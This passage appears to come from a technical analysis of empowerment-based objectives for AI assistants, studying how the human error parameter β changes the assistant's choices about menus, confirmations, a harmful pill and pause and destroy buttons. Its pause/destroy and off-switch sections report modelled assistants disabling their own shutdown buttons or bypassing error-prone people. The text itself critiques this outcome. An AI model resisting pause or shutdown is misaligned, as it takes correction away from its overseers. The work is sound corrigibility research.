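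*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) reached a different conclusion, that the overall effect is significant once one accounts for the conditions that strengthen or weaken it. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found that offering more charities improved both donations and donors' experience, and described the problem as too little choice rather than too much.

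The small menus in Scheibehenne and colleagues' analysis had seven options on average and the large ones had 34. At ζ = 2, menus of those lengths have equal attainment power at β ≈ 2.80, so for anyone in the reference range the larger menu would have more. An average effect near zero is consistent with that but only weakly supports it, because the experiments mostly recorded how satisfied people were with their choice or whether they chose anything at all. Neither measure shows whether a person picked the option that best served their goal.

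The experiments also differ from the menu model, in which the person knows what they want and exactly one option provides it. Researchers who look for overload usually offer unfamiliar products, so that people cannot simply search for a favourite, and they expect overload only when no option is obviously best. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite experiments in which people with clear preferences were more likely to choose, and more satisfied, when they had more options. The overload experiments are therefore a poor basis for estimating how β changes with menu length.

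In the model, a person always picks something, but many shoppers at the large jam table bought nothing. If a long menu makes people give up, their chance of attaining any goal on it falls, and the best menu length could be shorter than the formula implies, even for someone with a high β.

### Splitting a long menu into steps

An assistant can also reduce mistakes without removing options. Suppose it arranges the 64 options as three successive menus of four, like the categories and subcategories of an online shop. The person knows which category contains what they want, but they miss it if they choose wrongly at any stage.

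At β = 3, they choose correctly from the last menu 87% of the time. At the middle menu, the right category is worth only 0.87, because they may still make a mistake at the last menu. This smaller difference in value lowers their accuracy to 82%. By the same reasoning, they choose correctly from the first menu 74% of the time. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 53% chance of getting what they want, compared with 24% when all 64 options appear at once.

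If the extra steps cause no loss through delay, splitting the menu raises attainment power at ζ = 2 from 1.90 to 4.15 bits. The best single menu, which has 19 options, reaches 2.40 bits. The split menu overtakes a plain menu of four at β ≈ 2.0 instead of 2.83, so the point where a ranking reverses depends on how the assistant presents the options as well as how many it offers.

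## Repeated choices: jumps and multiple solutions

In the split menu, the person chose less accurately at the first step than at the last, because their own later mistakes made a correct first choice worth less. This effect is modest over three steps, but it can reinforce itself when the same choice recurs. A person who expects to make mistakes later gains little from choosing well now, so the model gives them a lower chance of doing so, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. A single value of β can then be consistent with several very different estimates of what the person can achieve.

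### Staying or leaving

Heitzig and Potham give a simple example in an appendix to their 2025 paper. At each step, a person can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and returns them to the same choice, or leave, which gives no reward then or later. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Staying is better, and someone who always stayed would collect rewards worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

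Let p be the chance that the person stays at each step. The value V of facing the choice is p(1 + 0.99V), which gives V = p/(1 − 0.99p). Staying now is worth 1 + 0.99V, or 1/(1 − 0.99p), and leaving is worth zero. If the person has no habit either way, the logit rule requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β/(1 − 0.99p)))

The chance of staying appears on both sides because the person's future behaviour affects how much staying is worth now. Solving for β instead of p shows how many solutions there are:

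β = (1 − 0.99p) ln[p/(1 − p)]

As p increases from 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 0.289 at p = 0.79, falls to 0.074 at p = 0.998, and then rises without limit. Every β between 0.074 and 0.289 therefore corresponds to three values of p.

| β | Low solution: chance of staying (value) | Middle solution | High solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (0.99) | none | none |
| 0.1 | 56% (1.2) | 98.7% (42) | 99.995% (99.5) |
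| 0.2 | 63% (1.7) | 93% (12) | almost 100% (100) |
| 0.28 | 74% (2.8) | 84% (4.9) | almost 100% (100) |
| 0.3 | none | none | almost 100% (100) |

Heitzig and Potham call the low solution pessimistic and the high one optimistic. In the low solution, the person expects to leave soon, so they see little difference between the options and often do leave. In the high solution, they expect to stay for a long time, so leaving looks much worse than staying and they almost never do it. Either expectation leads to behaviour that confirms it, so to tell which solution applies, one would need to know what the person expects of their own future behaviour as well as β.

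The paper gives a different interval, from 0.203 to 0.78, but its equations do not support those figures. It reports that two extra solutions appear near p = 0.51 when β reaches 0.203. Staying is always worth at least 1 more than leaving, so at that β the chance of staying must be at least 55%, which rules out p = 0.51. The extra pair appears near p = 0.998, above the existing solution, not below it. Heitzig and Potham's main point, that even a tiny problem can have three solutions, is correct.

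### A jump from 4 to 100

As β rises past 0.289, the low and middle solutions merge and disappear, leaving only the high one. The low solution has reached a value of 3.6 by then, while the high solution has a value of 100, so an arbitrarily small increase in β multiplies the estimate by almost 30.

The estimate jumps at a different place when β falls. Starting from the high solution, the estimate follows it down to β = 0.074, where its value is still 84. Below that point, only the low solution exists, with a value of 1.2.

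In the main text of the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham conjecture that one can single out a "principal" solution by starting at β = 0, where there is only one solution, and following it continuously as β rises. Their appendix casts doubt on this, and the corrected calculation confirms the doubt. The path follows the low solution (the appendix gives the high one) and ends at β = 0.289. To continue without a jump, one would have to follow the middle solution back down to β = 0.074 and then the high solution up again.

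They also suggest fixing β and raising the discount factor from zero to 0.99, but leave open whether this would cause similar problems. It does in this example. At β = 0.3, the low solution disappears when the discount factor reaches about 0.98, and the value jumps from 3.7 to 49. There is no jump up to 0.99 only if β is below 0.289, where the path ends at the low solution, or above about 0.40.

### The same jump when value is a chance of success

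The β in this example is on a different scale from the reference range, because total value can reach 100 instead of 1. The example also breaks a rule of Heitzig and Potham's own framework, that a person attains a goal at most once, which makes value a probability. An example that follows the rule can still have several solutions.

Suppose somebody is searching a beach for a ring. In each minute of searching they find it with probability h, and each minute they may also give up for good. If delay does not matter, continuing is worth h/(1 − (1 − h)p), where p is the chance of continuing each minute. With h = 1%, this is the value of staying in the earlier example divided by 100. The equation for p is therefore the same, except that β has to be 100 times as large, and it has three solutions when β is between 7.4 and 28.9.

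That interval starts just above the reference range, but some laboratory estimates of β fall inside it. With a 5% chance of success each minute, the interval runs from 5.4 to 6.7, entirely within the reference range. At β = 6, the searcher finds the ring 12%, 41% or 93% of the time, depending on the solution. If the chance of success is above about 9% a minute, there is only one solution at every β, so the problem arises only in tasks that need persistence.

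Multiple solutions also make rank reversals harder to locate. Suppose that instead of helping the person search, an assistant could hire a diver who finds the ring half the time. At β = 6, searching ranks below the diver in the low solution and above the diver in the high one. If the assistant follows the low solution as β increases from 0, its estimate for searching jumps from about 20% to 97% near β = 6.7, so the ranking reverses without the two options coming close to a tie.

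### Why averaging can fail

Programs usually solve such equations by guessing the value of each state, using the guesses to calculate new values, and repeating. This works reliably if the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The equations then have exactly one solution, and repeating the update converges to it from any starting guesses.

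Heitzig and Potham's model of people averages the values of the options, weighted by how often the person chooses each of them. Its equations always have at least one solution, but Heitzig and Potham note that the update need not be a contraction unless β is small. For the choice between staying and leaving, if the guess for V rises by a small amount, the new value rises by that amount times

0.99p × [1 + β(1 + 0.99V)(1 − p)]

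The factor 0.99p is the direct effect, since a better future counts only if the person stays to enjoy it. The expression in square brackets adds an indirect effect, because a better future also makes the person more likely to stay. At the middle solution for β = 0.2, the direct effect is 0.92 and the total is 1.09. Because the total exceeds 1, each update moves a nearby guess further from that solution. A guess below 12.35 ends at 1.7, and a guess above it ends at 100.

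Learning algorithms can have the same difficulty. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, tested SARSA, a standard method that learns the value of actions from experience, on a problem with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. With choices made by the logit rule at β = 16.55, its estimates never settled. The equations have two solutions at that β, and random variation in the learner's experience kept moving its estimates from one to the other. Asadi and Littman believed this to be the first published example with two solutions. (Heitzig and Potham suspected that such cases were common knowledge but had not found a simple reference.)

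This matters for the method Heitzig and Potham propose for large problems, which first learns how people behave using a related procedure. They expect that phase to converge reliably, but even if it does, the result may depend on the starting values. In the example at β = 0.2, a learner that updates smoothly from values of zero would reach the pessimistic solution.

If the person is instead assumed to plan as though all their later choices will be perfect, staying is worth 100 whatever they actually do later, so there is only one solution for each β. A fixed error rate also gives a single solution, because this kind of averaging never increases the distance between two sets of guesses, as Asadi and Littman show. With a 5% chance of leaving by mistake at each step, the value is 16. Multiple solutions arise because the modelled person both foresees their own mistakes and makes fewer of them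 when more is at stake.

### The free-energy recursion

The free-energy model offers another way to carry values back from later steps. It replaces the average with the value of the decision after subtracting the cost of deliberation:

F = (1/β) log Σ p₀(a) exp(β × [reward + 0.99 × F at the next state])

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, derive this recursion for decision trees of finite length, which can be solved by working backwards from the end. They let each decision have its own β.

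The recursion is a contraction even when states repeat. If two sets of guesses for the later values differ by at most d, then after discounting, the value of each option differs by at most 0.99d, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most exp(0.99βd). Their weighted average changes by at most the same factor, and taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a difference of at most 0.99d. Each update therefore removes at least 1% of the remaining error, and reducing it a hundredfold takes at most 459 updates.

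In the example, raising the later value by a small amount raises F by 0.99p times that amount. There is no indirect effect through the policy, because a small shift away from the best policy does not change F to first order. Since 0.99p is always below 1, the solution also changes smoothly with β and cannot disappear.

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) proves that the solution is unique in general, including for people who distrust their own beliefs and lean towards the worst case. This result is useful here because Heitzig and Potham's modelled person assumes that the assistant will take the worst action it has not ruled out. *Simulation-Based Optimistic Policy Iteration For Multi-Agent MDPs with Kullback-Leibler Control Cost* (2024) states the contraction property for several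 agents that minimise a shared cost.

For the choice between staying and leaving, with an even default, the recursion becomes

F = (1/β) log[½ exp(β(1 + 0.99F)) + ½]

| β | Value by averaging | F | Chance of staying in the free-energy model | Expected reward from those choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.2, 42 or 99.5 | 1.10 | 55% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.7, 12 or 100 | 1.23 | 61% | 1.5 |
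| 0.3 | 100 | 1.41 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.00 | 82% | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 4.37 | 98% | 29 |
| 1 | 100 | 30.7 | almost 100% | 100 |

The jump is gone, but expected reward still rises from 4.3 to 29 as β goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and it is close to 100 by β = 0.8. So a moderate error in β can still change the estimate by a large factor. The two models also give different results for the same β. At β = 0.3, the person stays almost forever in the averaging model but leaves after about three steps on average in the free-energy model.

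### The cost of counting deliberation

F subtracts a penalty for deliberation from the expected reward, so it does not forecast what the person will achieve. At β = 1, they stay practically always and collect 100, yet F is only 30.7. The penalty accounts for the other 69.3, because making a near-certain choice when the default is even takes one bit of deliberation at every step. An assistant that used F as a chance of success would underrate people who reliably succeed with effort.

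One remedy is to use F only to predict the person's choices, and then average the actual rewards from those choices, as in the last column of the table. Once the choices are fixed, averaging has a single solution too. This remedy would fit into Heitzig and Potham's 2025 framework, which separates the value that guides a person's behaviour from their actual chance of attaining a goal. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that, in a closely related model, the actual reward never falls as β rises. The argument also covers a cost for departing from a default.

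The remedy does not change the predicted behaviour, which can look odd in long tasks. In the search with a 1% chance of success each minute, a free-energy person with β = 7 and a default of carrying on half the time finds the ring only 1.1% of the time. Deciding afresh each minute to carry on would take about 100 bits in total. At β = 7 each bit subtracts 0.10 from the free-energy value, so the total penalty would be about ten times the value of the ring. Most people do not reconsider every minute. If the default is to carry on 99 times out of 100, the same person finds the ring more than 99% of the time, so over many steps the default policy can matter more than β.

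Pitis studies a version with no default policy, which adds a bonus for the entropy of the person's choices instead of subtracting a penalty. The formula is the same except that it sums the exponentials rather than averaging them. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose an action rather than having someone else impose it. The bonus changes how people appear to behave, although it might seem attractive in an estimate of empowerment.

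In the example, staying preserves a choice between two options, and leaving ends all choice. With the entropy bonus, a person with β = 0.1 stays 99.995% of the time, compared with 55% under the default-weighted average. At β = 0.01, the value of the situation is about 365, although no behaviour can earn more than 100. Most of that value comes from having a choice to make, which looks valuable because the person chooses almost at random. Attainment power already increases with the number of attainable goals, so an assistant that also included this bonus in each goal's value would count options twice.

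Transport researchers have met the same difficulty in models of route choice. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) points out that in the standard model, adding a road at a junction always makes the junction more attractive. It adds a parameter that penalises junctions with many exits. Averaging the exponentials under a uniform default over n options has a similar effect, because it subtracts (log n)/β from the junction's value.

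The guarantee of a single solution also depends on discounting. Pitis gives an example in which a safe action has a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while a risky action has a reward of −25 and doubles it, as an investment might. A perfect chooser always takes the safe action and gets a total of 20. With the entropy bonus, there is no finite solution below β ≈ 0.38, because a person who chooses noisily takes the risky action too often. This cannot happen when value is a discounted chance of attaining a goal.

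### Games without cycles

In *A Fair Objective*, Heitzig and Potham assume that the game is finite and has no cycles, so no state can recur. They also take the person's behaviour as given, so the logit rule is no longer part of the theory, though they still use it in their examples. Both changes remove the problem from the theory. Without cycles, one can work backwards from the final states, and each step has exactly one answer.

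Any repeated choice with a deadline fits this restriction if each state includes the time. The choice between staying and leaving with 50 steps to go is then a different state from the same choice with 49 to go. If nothing has any value after the last step, working backwards from that step is the same as starting the averaging update from zero. At β = 0.2, the value never rises above 1.7, however many steps there are. At β = 0.3, it is about 4 with 50 steps to go and about 90 with 300. In long games, a small change in β can therefore still change the estimate greatly, even though each β has only one solution.

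What happens after the deadline can matter just as much. Suppose the game at β = 0.2 ends with a prize for anyone who is still there. As the number of steps grows, the value of the choice falls towards 1.7 if the prize is worth 12, but rises towards 100 if it is worth 13. A deadline selects one of the solutions, but which one can depend on an assumption about the distant future that nobody can check.

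## What an assistant would do at different inverse temperatures

Heitzig and Potham apply their objective to small decision problems in which an assistant can act for a person, ask the person, or give the person a new way to act. Besides the best menu length, these problems concern labelled buttons, requests for confirmation, a harmful pill, and buttons that pause or destroy the assistant. In each case, the assistant's best action depends on how often it expects the person to make mistakes, so the best action can change with β.

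The objective builds on attainment power. A power of W bits is worth as much as 2^W goals that the person can attain with certainty, so n = 2^W is an effective number of attainable goals. In the numerical examples for the pill and the pause and destroy buttons, the assistant treats 1/n as a penalty at each step and tries to keep the discounted sum of these penalties low. Going from one goal to two lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only about 0.0001. The assistant therefore gives far more weight to preventing a large loss of power than to adding to power the person already has.

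### Labelled buttons

Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done, and the assistant does not know which. It can do either task immediately, or it can offer two labeled buttons and commit to doing the task named on the button the person chooses. If it acts alone, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so n is 1 and attainment power is 0 bits. If it offers the buttons, the person chooses between the two tasks.

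At ζ = 2, such a menu overtakes a single option at a β of about 0.88, where the person presses the right button 71% of the time. Raising ζ moves this crossing to a higher β, but it reaches β = 3 only if ζ is above 14. The assistant therefore offers the buttons to anyone in the reference range under any ordinary preference for reliability.

In the full example, the person has a third option, pressing nothing, which adds another way to go wrong. If neither task gets done when the person presses nothing, the crossing rises to β ≈ 1.57. The published rules instead let the assistant pick a task itself. Some of those picks are right, which lowers the crossing to about 1.1.

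The labels matter more than β. Without labels, the modelled person expects the worst from each button, so they see no difference between the buttons and press one at random. If the assistant then responds to the press, each goal has a 50% chance and attainment power is −1 bit at ζ = 2. Raising β does not help, because it makes the person more responsive to differences in value, and here they see none. Standard empowerment is 1 bit with or without the labels. According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to make commitments, since it does not model what people believe.

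The paper also proves that, in general, if the person is a perfect chooser and the assistant always takes its best action, committing openly to its best plan is never worse than keeping its options open. The proof does not cover finite β. In the two-button example, the best plan changes at low β from obeying the buttons to ignoring them.

The assistant follows a soft rule with its own parameter, so its choices shift gradually around a crossing. If that parameter is 5 and the assistant considers only power in the next state, then in a choice between one labelling and one task it offers the buttons 58% of the time to a person with β = 1 and 95% of the time to a person with β = 3.

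### Asking for confirmation

In the confirmation problem, the person orders task A or task B, and the assistant asks for confirmation a fixed number of times before it obeys. If the person contradicts the order at any point, the process starts again. The person has to state the choice k times in a row, makes a mistake with probability ε each time, and loses a little value with every step of delay. With a discount factor γ per step, the discounted chance of getting the right task is

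C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)]

The assistant picks the k that makes C largest. Both goals have the same C, so ζ has no effect on the choice.

This is the 2026 formula. The 2025 version leaves out the first γ^k, so it discounts the time lost to restarts but not the time that a successful round of confirmations takes. At γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the omission changes the answer:

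| Times the person states the choice | C in the 2025 version | C in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.984 | **0.964** |
| 3 | **0.988** | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The earlier assistant asks for confirmation twice and the later one asks once. Only the later formula is consistent, because attainment power discounts a goal for every step needed to reach it.

An error rate of 10% corresponds to β ≈ 2.2 for a choice between two options one unit apart, which is below the reference range. As β rises, errors become rarer and confirmation adds less. Under the 2026 formula, the request disappears when the error rate falls to 1.05%, at β ≈ 4.5. An assistant would therefore ask a person at the bottom of the reference range to confirm, but not a person at the top. Under the 2025 formula the request never disappears, because a confirmation that succeeds the first time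 costs nothing. That assistant would ask for one confirmation throughout the range. (The 2025 version also gives an approximation for very small error rates, which implies about 100 statements of the choice. Its own formula gives two.)

The crossing comes from comparing an error with a delay. A second statement removes nearly all of the errors left after the first, and it costs one more step, or about 1% of the value. It is worth asking for when the error rate is above roughly 1%. The person's patience therefore matters as much as their β:

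| Value lost per step of delay | Error rate at which confirmation stops | β at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 6.9 |

Clicking a dialogue box usually takes a second or two, and few goals lose 1% of their value in that time. With a more realistic discount, the assistant would ask almost everyone in the reference range.

At very low β, the number of requests falls again. Heitzig and Potham point out that a person who makes many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct order. If the person answers at random, a confirmation carries no information. With γ = 0.99, the 2026 assistant requires three statements when β is between about 0.19 and 1.9, two when β is slightly below that interval, and one when β is below 0.06.

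Overestimating β lowers C more than underestimating it. If the assistant assumes β = 7 for a person whose β is 3, it skips the confirmation and C is 0.943 instead of 0.976. If it assumes β = 3 for a person whose β is 7, it asks for confirmation unnecessarily and C is 0.980 instead of 0.989. Letting the assistant ask is therefore the better choice when a designer is unsure of β.

### Errors in the confirmation itself

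These results hold the error rate fixed, regardless of how much a mistake matters. Under the logit rule, people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and little is lost by denying a correct order because the person can order again. Suppose a person with β = 3 chooses by the logit rule at every step and correctly foresees what follows. With a single order, they choose correctly 95% of the time and C is 0.94. With one confirmation, starting again is worth 0.88, so confirming a correct order gains them only about 0.12. They confirm it 59% of the time and give the right order in the first place only 60% of the time.

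For such a person, asking for one confirmation lowers C at every β. Confirmation helps with slips that happen at a steady rate, such as pressing the wrong key, but not if people become careless as soon as they can undo a choice. Real people probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since hardly anyone would reject a correct order 41% of the time.

A more familiar problem is that people stop reading the question. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to decide when to act, ask or refuse, cites long-standing human factors research that links frequent confirmation prompts to automation bias and alarm fatigue. The model can represent this as the share of prompts that the person accepts without reading. At γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, one confirmation helps unless that share exceeds 87%. At an error rate of 2%, the threshold is 46%. Fatigue therefore lowers the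 β at which the assistant should stop asking.

People also dislike constant checking. One participant in the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task alone than check every step an agent takes, and participants accepted less frequent confirmation when the agent was accurate. Those checks were meant to catch the agent's mistakes, not the person's, so the study shows how much checking people will tolerate but not how often a person must make mistakes to justify a request for confirmation.

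Both versions of the model also assume that the assistant cares only about the person's power in the next state. The 2025 version predicts that a far-sighted assistant would ask more often, because the person keeps a choice between two tasks for as long as the assistant waits. If the assistant also counts the time after the task, when the person no longer has that choice, this reason to ask applies even if the person chooses perfectly, and the assistant may ask for confirmation at every β. If it stops counting once the task is done, every further question adds a penalty, and a far-sighted assistant would hurry instead. The designer's choice of what to count after the task can therefore have more effect than β on whether the assistant asks.

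### A harmful pill

An assistant can give a person a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power because it adds one thing they could do. If they took it, staying alive would be the only goal they could attain from then on.

In the 2025 version's numerical example, the person can already attain 100 goals with certainty and the assistant discounts the future by 1% per step. Suppose the person could also take the pill reliably if they wanted to. Supplying it raises n from 100 to 101, which saves a cost of 0.0001 per step. A coma raises the cost by 0.99 per step, and the discounted total over the future is about 98. The assistant supplies the pill only if the saving is larger than the expected loss:

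0.0001 > p × 98

where p is the chance per step that the person takes the pill. The threshold is about one in a million.

If taking the pill were a mistake in a choice between two options one unit apart, an error rate of one in a million would require β ≈ 13.8. That is nearly twice the top of the reference range and above the laboratory estimates for people. The result depends on how much power the person already has, because the threshold error rate falls roughly as 1/n². The crossing is at β ≈ 9.2 for a person with ten attainable goals and β ≈ 5.7 for a person with two. It is inside the reference range only for people with fewer than about 3.5 attainable goals, who gain the most from one more.

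A high β only prevents the person from taking the pill by accident. The 2025 assistant predicts the future as if the person were equally likely to have any of the possible goals, including being in a coma. With 100 other goals, even a perfect chooser would take the pill on purpose about once in 101 steps, roughly ten thousand times as often as the threshold allows, so the assistant withholds the pill at every β. Most people would want this outcome, but the assistant reaches it by greatly overestimating how many people wish to be in a coma, and the same assumption about goals could make it withhold a kitchen knife.

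Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because its objective gives extra weight to those with the least power.

### Pause and destroy buttons

The assistant may have a pause button, which the person can press again to restart it, and a destroy button. The assistant can enable or disable both. The person can attain n = y goals while the assistant is active and only x without its help. Each enabled button adds one goal. The assistant expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q at each step.

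The person loses y − x goals briefly in a pause and permanently in destruction. When x and y are large and close together, the assistant enables the pause button if p(y − x) is below about 1, which means the person expects to lose fewer goals through pauses than the one goal the button adds.

With y = 100 and a 1% discount per step, the equations of the 2026 version give these thresholds:

| Button | Chance of use per step | The assistant enables the button if x is above |
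|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1% | 49 |
| Pause | 0.1% | 8 |
| Destroy, with pauses at 1% | 1% | never, for x up to 100 |
| Destroy, with pauses at 1% | 0.1% | 92 |

The 2025 version puts the first of these thresholds near 1. Its formula multiplies the chance of destruction by the chance of a pause, which wrongly assumes that nobody could destroy an active assistant. Once this is corrected, an assistant that doubles a person's power would be close to disabling its own pause button at a use rate of only 1%.

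Heitzig and Potham also consider x = 90 and y = 100, where the assistant enables the pause button as long as p is below about 1 in 11. If pauses occur at 1% of steps, it enables the destroy button only when q is below about 0.08%. If every use is treated as a two-option mistake, these thresholds correspond to β ≈ 2.3, just below the reference range, and β ≈ 7.1, just above it. Across the whole range, this assistant would allow itself to be paused but not destroyed.

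That conversion is weaker than the one for confirmations, because people often press such buttons on purpose. Deliberate use does not fall as β rises, and a person who wants to stop the assistant becomes more likely to succeed. If there are about 100 equally likely goals, even a perfect chooser would press each button about 1% of the time. The assistant would then never enable the destroy button, however high β is. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant may sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, but consider it unclear whether this is undesirable, since the assistant refuses only when refusing increases human power. That argument depends on the assistant correctly estimating how useful it is, and people need a stop button most when that estimate is wrong.

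### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

An older model of the same problem gives β a more direct role. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. It wants whatever is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to bypass them. If the person chooses by the logit rule, it may have one. (Their β is a temperature, so zero means perfect choice.)

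They assume that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, but it is easier to see when the robot switches between acting and asking if its plan has only two possible outcomes. Suppose the plan is worth 1 to the person with probability g, which is above one half, and −1 otherwise, while switching the robot off is worth 0. If asked, the person makes the right decision with probability c. Acting at once is worth 2g − 1 on average and asking is worth g + c − 1, so the robot asks only if c is greater than g.

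A robot that is 95% sure of its plan therefore defers to anyone with β above 2.9. The threshold rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, so this range of confidence levels moves it across almost the entire reference range. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model by letting the robot learn about the person's tastes from earlier choices, and treats the degree of bounded rationality as one of the person's characteristics.

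The two theories also differ when a person presses the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot has no reason to defer if the chance of a press is fixed and unrelated to the quality of the plan. Heitzig and Potham's assistant also assumes a fixed chance, yet it usually keeps its pause button, because being able to pause it counts as a goal in its own right. The assistant can lose that reason if it becomes more confident in its own usefulness, but not if it only becomes more confident about what the person wants.

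### When the assistant can influence β

Heitzig and Potham let β depend on the situation, so their assistant has a reason to seek out situations in which people choose well. With the two labelled buttons at ζ = 2, raising a person's β from 1 to 3 adds 0.76 bits of attainment power, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds 0.12 bits. An assistant could raise β by giving people a clearer display or more time to decide, and it would gain most by helping those who make the most mistakes.

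An assistant could also score well by overestimating how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and specifically mention the model of human behaviour. An assistant that assumes too high a β would skip useful confirmations, offer menus that are too long and enable buttons that people press by accident, while calculating that it was increasing their power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their bounds are for the modelled person and apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

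### The crossing points together

Heitzig and Potham do not give any of these crossings as values of β. The one for labelled buttons follows directly from the logit rule. The confirmation, pill, pause and destroy models use fixed probabilities. The table converts these to values of β by treating them as error rates in a choice between two options one unit apart, with no habit that favours either. For the pill and the buttons, the conversion also assumes that the person uses them only by mistake. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the assistant and the person discount each step by 1%.

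| Change in the assistant's action as β rises | Crossing β | Position relative to the reference range (3 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers two labelled buttons instead of acting alone, at ζ = 2 | 0.9 (1.1 to 1.6 if the person can also pass) | Below |
| Asks for one confirmation instead of two, 2026 formula | 1.9 | Below |
| Asks for one confirmation instead of two, 2025 formula | 2.9 | Just below |
| Stops asking for confirmation, 2026 formula | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.9 for discounts from 5% to 0.1%) | Inside |
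| Stops asking for confirmation, 2025 formula | None | No crossing |
| Supplies the pill to a person with 100 attainable goals | 13.8 | Above |
| Supplies the pill to a person with two attainable goals | 5.7 | Inside |
| Enables the pause button, with x = 90 and y = 100 | 2.3 | Below |
| Enables the destroy button as well, with pauses at 1% | 7.1 | Just above |
| Defers to the person in the off-switch game when 99% sure of its plan | 4.6 | Inside |

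## Simulations, parameter sweeps and assistants that have been built

The crossing points so far come from formulas for small decision problems. Researchers have also simulated large numbers of environments and built assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment. None of the studies below varies β and records how an empowerment estimate changes. Their results are still relevant to rank reversals because each study involves an assumption about how well the person chooses.

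### Random environments with a perfect chooser

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person takes one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes. Each outcome is a possible goal. The simulation draws the outcome probabilities of each action at random. The person always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

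Over all 50,000 states, standard empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497 bits. The attainment floor, the lowest quantity in the chain of bounds, averaged 0.274 bits. Attainment power at ζ = 1 averaged 1.228 bits, which corresponds to attaining a given goal a little under half the time. Of an observer's initial 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, an average of 1.69 bits remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome, and 0.14 bits because one action was the best choice for two goals.

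The estimates mostly ranked the states within an environment in the same order. Standard empowerment and goal revelation put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order (average Kendall's τ = 0.75). The attainment floor, which ranks states exactly as attainment power does in this simulation, matched goal revelation on 81% of pairs and standard empowerment on 79%.

They agreed less often about the best state. The same state ranked first for both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were between good states, and the state with the highest revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

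Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also varied the numbers of goals and actions and the noise in the outcomes. Empowerment and revelation disagreed on 7% of pairs with three outcomes and four actions, and on 15% with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Agreement was higher when each action made a few outcomes much more likely than the rest. These environments favour standard empowerment, since every outcome is something the person might want. Adding switches that nobody cares about would lower the agreement, possibly to zero.

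The person always chose optimally, so these disagreements come from the definitions, not from β. At β = 0, goal revelation would be zero in every state, so it could not rank the states. Between these two extremes, the result depends on how many good actions each goal has.

Two imaginary vending machines, each with eight buttons and five kinds of snack, illustrate this. On machine A, five buttons each deliver a different snack for certain, and the other three deliver a snack at random. Machine B has two reliable buttons for each of four snacks and does not stock the fifth. A person who might want any of the five snacks, and has no habit that favours any button, gets the right one this often:

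| β | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 52% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Infinity | 100% | 80% |

At ζ = 1, attainment power ranks B first below β ≈ 2.75 and A first above it. At ζ = 2, the ranking reverses at about 3.9, which is inside the reference range. With the simple menus, the ranking reversed only when ζ was above 1. Here it also reverses at ζ = 1 because B has a spare button for each snack it sells.

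The same effect can be written as a formula for any state in which each outcome satisfies one goal. If the default is even and β is small, the sum of the chances of attaining each goal is approximately

1 + β × Σ Var(g)

where Var(g) is the variance, across actions, of the chance that an action attains goal g. The sum of variances is 0.5 for machine A and 0.75 for machine B. At infinite β, only the single best action for each goal matters. Repeating the simulation at several values of β would show how often random states swap places for this reason.

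Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 assistant in a gridworld with a key and a door. It succeeded in all five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. All the runs used the same setting of human error, so it is unknown whether a different β would have changed what the assistant did.

### Routes and goals at different values of β

In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) varied β from 100 down to 0.01 and computed free-energy policies for an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal square. These policies minimize the expected number of steps plus the information used divided by β. Bumping into a wall wastes a step but does no other harm.

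Their default policy for each goal is the average mix of moves that the agent uses on its way there. The information penalty is therefore zero if the agent uses the same mix on every square, and larger if it has to react differently to different squares.

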